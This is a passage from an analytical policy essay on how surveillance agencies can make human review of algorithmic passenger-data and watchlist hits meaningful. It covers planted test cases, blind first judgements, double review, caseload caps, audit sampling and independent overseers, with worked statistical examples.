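### Judging a hit before seeing the score

Reviewers could first examine the file without the software's score or explanation and record a provisional answer. They would then see both and could change their answer, but the record would show any change. An auditor could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong score.

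Volunteers who felt certain of their first answer in a face-matching task were less likely to follow the system's mistakes, so this design may help reviewers who can form a firm opinion. It will help less when the file contains little evidence. The EDPS recommends the design for tasks that are not urgent, which rules out most live face alerts.

It also takes time. Two extra minutes for each of Germany's 247,042 cases in 2025 would have added about 8,200 hours, or nearly five full-time posts.

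Even when the score is hidden, analysts know that every file in their queue is a hit. An agency could mix in the records of travellers whom the software did not flag, but analysts would then be reading innocent people's files merely to stay alert. The agency could avoid that intrusion by using invented records instead.

### Planting false hits

Airports already test their security screeners by having software add a picture of a weapon or another threat to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it. This tests whether screeners miss real threats. A surveillance agency would also need to plant false hits, to test whether its reviewers confirm hits on innocent people.

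AP, the Dutch regulator, proposed similar measures in its draft guidance. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the draft suggested counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output and using "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately wrong data or results. The Dutch government announced in July 2025 that the guidelines were ready (Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025)).

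Suppose a passenger information unit plants 200 false hits over a year and its reviewers reject 150. The estimated catch rate is 150/200, or 75%. The usual formula for the uncertainty due to chance gives

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 75% ± 6 percentage points.

The true rate is probably between 69% and 81%, if the plants resemble the real false hits and reviewers treat both the same way. If the unit also received 10,000 real false hits that year, its reviewers probably confirmed between 1,900 and 3,100 of them.

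But suppose reviewers recognised 80 of the plants, perhaps because the invented passport numbers looked odd, and rejected them all. They then caught only 70 of the other 120, or 58%. At that rate they would have confirmed about 4,200 of the false hits in the real caseload. The six-point margin does not account for this, because it covers only chance variation. To reduce the problem, the unit could make plants from old cases in which investigators later established the truth, and ask reviewers afterwards which files they suspected were plants.

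The unit should also plant true hits, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200 false ones. If reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 planted true hits and 50 of the 200 false ones, their sensitivity would be about 2.0, the same as the balanced reviewer's in the previous section. Their threshold would be about −0.3, meaning they were slightly too ready to confirm.

The results measure the unit's performance much more precisely than any one employee's. If 20 reviewers each receive ten planted false hits, the unit's catch rate is based on 200 decisions, but each reviewer's is based on only ten. A reviewer who rejects seven could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, so managers should not discipline anyone on that basis.

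Staff would also have to stop each wrongly confirmed planted case before it reached the police. Planted cases can test only for mistakes that a reviewer could discover, such as confirming a hit on a traveller with the wrong date of birth, or on one whose odd route the airline's notes explain. They cannot test how reviewers would judge a real smuggler whose file looks exactly like a tourist's.

### Two reviewers and fewer hits

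A second reviewer adds more if neither reviewer knows the other's answer. The EU AI Act's two-person rule does not clearly require this. When the two disagree, the agency can drop the hit, which protects innocent people but loses more targets, or ask a third person to decide. Frequent disagreement also shows that reviewers often make mistakes, because one of the two must be wrong each time.

Reviewing everything twice roughly doubles the work, but an agency could reserve double review for the hardest cases. Germany had 4,615 pattern cases in 2025. Giving each one a second, hour-long review would have taken fewer than three full-time posts.

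A caseload cap would give every hit a minimum amount of time. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on hits can handle 120 a day at half an hour per hit. If the software produces 300 a day, the agency has to either hire more reviewers or cut the number to about 120 by narrowing its criteria or raising the threshold. Hits left over at the end of the day should lapse, or they would build up into the queue the cap was meant to prevent.

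Raising the threshold means missing some targets, and an agency that fears an attack will dislike letting staffing levels determine how many. But it already misses some unintentionally when tired reviewers reject true hits. Caps work less well for watchlists, because a name and date of birth either match or don't, which leaves no threshold to raise. To stay under a cap, the agency would have to search fewer flights or shorten the list.

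Time alone does not guarantee a good check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. If the law requires an individual check of each hit, passenger data reviewers cannot skip the easy ones, so managers have to limit the number of hits.

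### Reasons and samples

Written reasons can give an inspector something to check, but agencies sometimes require them only when a reviewer overrules the software, which makes rejecting a hit more work than confirming it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends requiring reasons for confirming hits too, and ensuring that reviewers' careers do not suffer when they overrule the software.

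For pattern hits, the form could include a field for a fact that the pattern did not already contain. This would make empty reasons easier to spot, although language models can now produce a fluent reason for almost any decision in seconds.

Auditors could also recheck a random sample of rejected hits. In the invented search of 10 million people, the careful reviewer rejected about 9,500 hits, of which nine were real targets. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the nine, so the auditors would learn little from a single year. They would do better to recheck mostly hits that the reviewer found difficult, along with some chosen at random.

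Sampling people whom the software never flagged is even less productive. There were ten real targets among 9.99 million such people. If auditors opened 10,000 of these files and found no target, they still could not rule out that the software had missed 3,000 targets. They would also have read the records of 10,000 people they had no grounds to suspect. Running the software on invented records of known offenders would test it better without exposing anyone.

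Samples of confirmed hits are more useful, particularly if the police report what happened afterwards. But the EDPS points out that sampling usually finds a mistake after the harm is done, and does not help people whose cases are not in the sample.

### Software that reviewers can follow

Some software is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how it reaches a result. For example, a simple scorecard might give a traveller two points for an unusual route, two for paying cash and one for booking late, and flag anyone with at least four. If a reviewer sees a score of five and discovers that the airline had cancelled the direct flight, they can remove the two points for the route, which leaves the traveller with three points, too few to be flagged.

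A large neural network provides no such calculation. Its developers can add a tool that estimates which details contributed most to the score, or finds the smallest change that would have avoided a flag. The reviewer might learn that the route mattered and could rerun the network with the correct one. But if the score stayed high, the reviewer would still not know whether the remaining reasons made sense.

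Added explanations can also mislead, as Bansal and colleagues found. The EDPS describes another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. The EDPS also cites research that found explanations more useful when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to answer correctly.

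An agency choosing between an opaque model and a transparent one should compare how many false hits remain after review. If a neural network produced 1,000 false hits and reviewers caught 70% of them, 300 would remain. A scorecard that produced 2,000 would leave only 200 if reviewers could catch 90%. These figures are invented, and a real network could easily do better than the scorecard. The best argument for opaque models is that they may make fewer mistakes, which matters more than almost anything reviewers do, but testing the software alone would not show which system harmed fewer people.

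### Language models as first readers

A language model could read each file before the analyst does and summarise it, point out contradictions or discard the weakest hits. Agencies have published little about whether they use language models this way, but current models are capable enough to make it tempting.

Suppose a model discards 90% of the false hits in the invented search and keeps 95% of the true ones. The careful reviewer then checks the remaining hits.

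| Process | True hits confirmed | False hits confirmed | Review time at five minutes per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer alone | 81 | 500 | 840 hours |
| Model first, reviewer remains just as careful | 77 | 50 | 90 hours |
| Model first, reviewer rejects half as often | 81 | 525 | 90 hours |

In the last row, the reviewer trusts hits that two machines have approved, and the gain in accuracy disappears. The middle row is optimistic, because the model will probably have left the reviewer with the difficult cases. Still, the unit saves about 750 hours. If it kept the same staff rather than using the model to cut jobs, they could spend 45 minutes on each remaining hit instead of five.

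Summaries carry a different risk, because an analyst who reads only a summary cannot notice an innocent explanation that the model left out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, by checking only the output. The model should therefore quote the passages it relies on, and the analyst should open the original before confirming a hit. After the analyst reaches a provisional decision, the agency could also use the model to look for evidence against that decision.

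Planted errors can test the model as well as the human reviewers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a method for testing AI judgement in science. Researchers establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error, and compare the AI's responses to a neutral request and to an explicit request to check for mistakes. A passenger information unit could change a date of birth in one document and see whether the conflict appears in the model's summary.

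Replacing human readers with a model might also encourage agencies to search more. Crootof and colleagues cite a report that the NSA minimised human review of surveillance data because it reasoned that sorting it without a human would not count as a "search" under the US Constitution. A language model can analyse millions of private messages much more thoroughly than matching them against a list of selectors can, so the state would learn far more about people who had done nothing suspicious, even though fewer analysts would see their messages.

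### Who can stop the system

An analyst can reject a hit but usually cannot change the software that produced it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish between people who check individual outputs, people who monitor the whole system, and people who enforce the rules. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, someone must be able to make the agency correct it.

That person should not depend on the agency. The EDPS cites a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would publish the results of tests on their reviewers and limit overseers' terms so that they do not grow too close to the people they supervise. An outside body also needs access to the software, the logs and the planted cases, and enough staff to examine them. France's surveillance commission has much of this access but already lacks capacity.

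Some outside bodies can already stop a search. In 2009, the American surveillance court blocked most of the NSA's searches of phone records until it had approved each identifier, and the Conseil d'État can prevent a French algorithm from running. But overseers may hesitate to shut down a whole system because the agency might then miss a real threat. They could more easily suspend a single search pattern, or stop the agency from acting on the pattern's hits until the reviewers pass a new test.

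The law would have to specify who bears the risk of an uncertain result. Suppose it requires reviewers to catch at least 70% of false hits. The unit that caught 150 of 200 plants would narrowly fail if it had to prove compliance, because its true rate could be as low as 69%. If the overseer had to prove a breach instead, even a unit that caught only 130 could continue, because its true rate could be as high as 72%. Green's approach would put the burden of proof on the agency. This would also give the unit a reason to run larger tests. If it caught 75% of 800 plants, the range for its true rate would narrow to between 72% and 78%, and it would pass.
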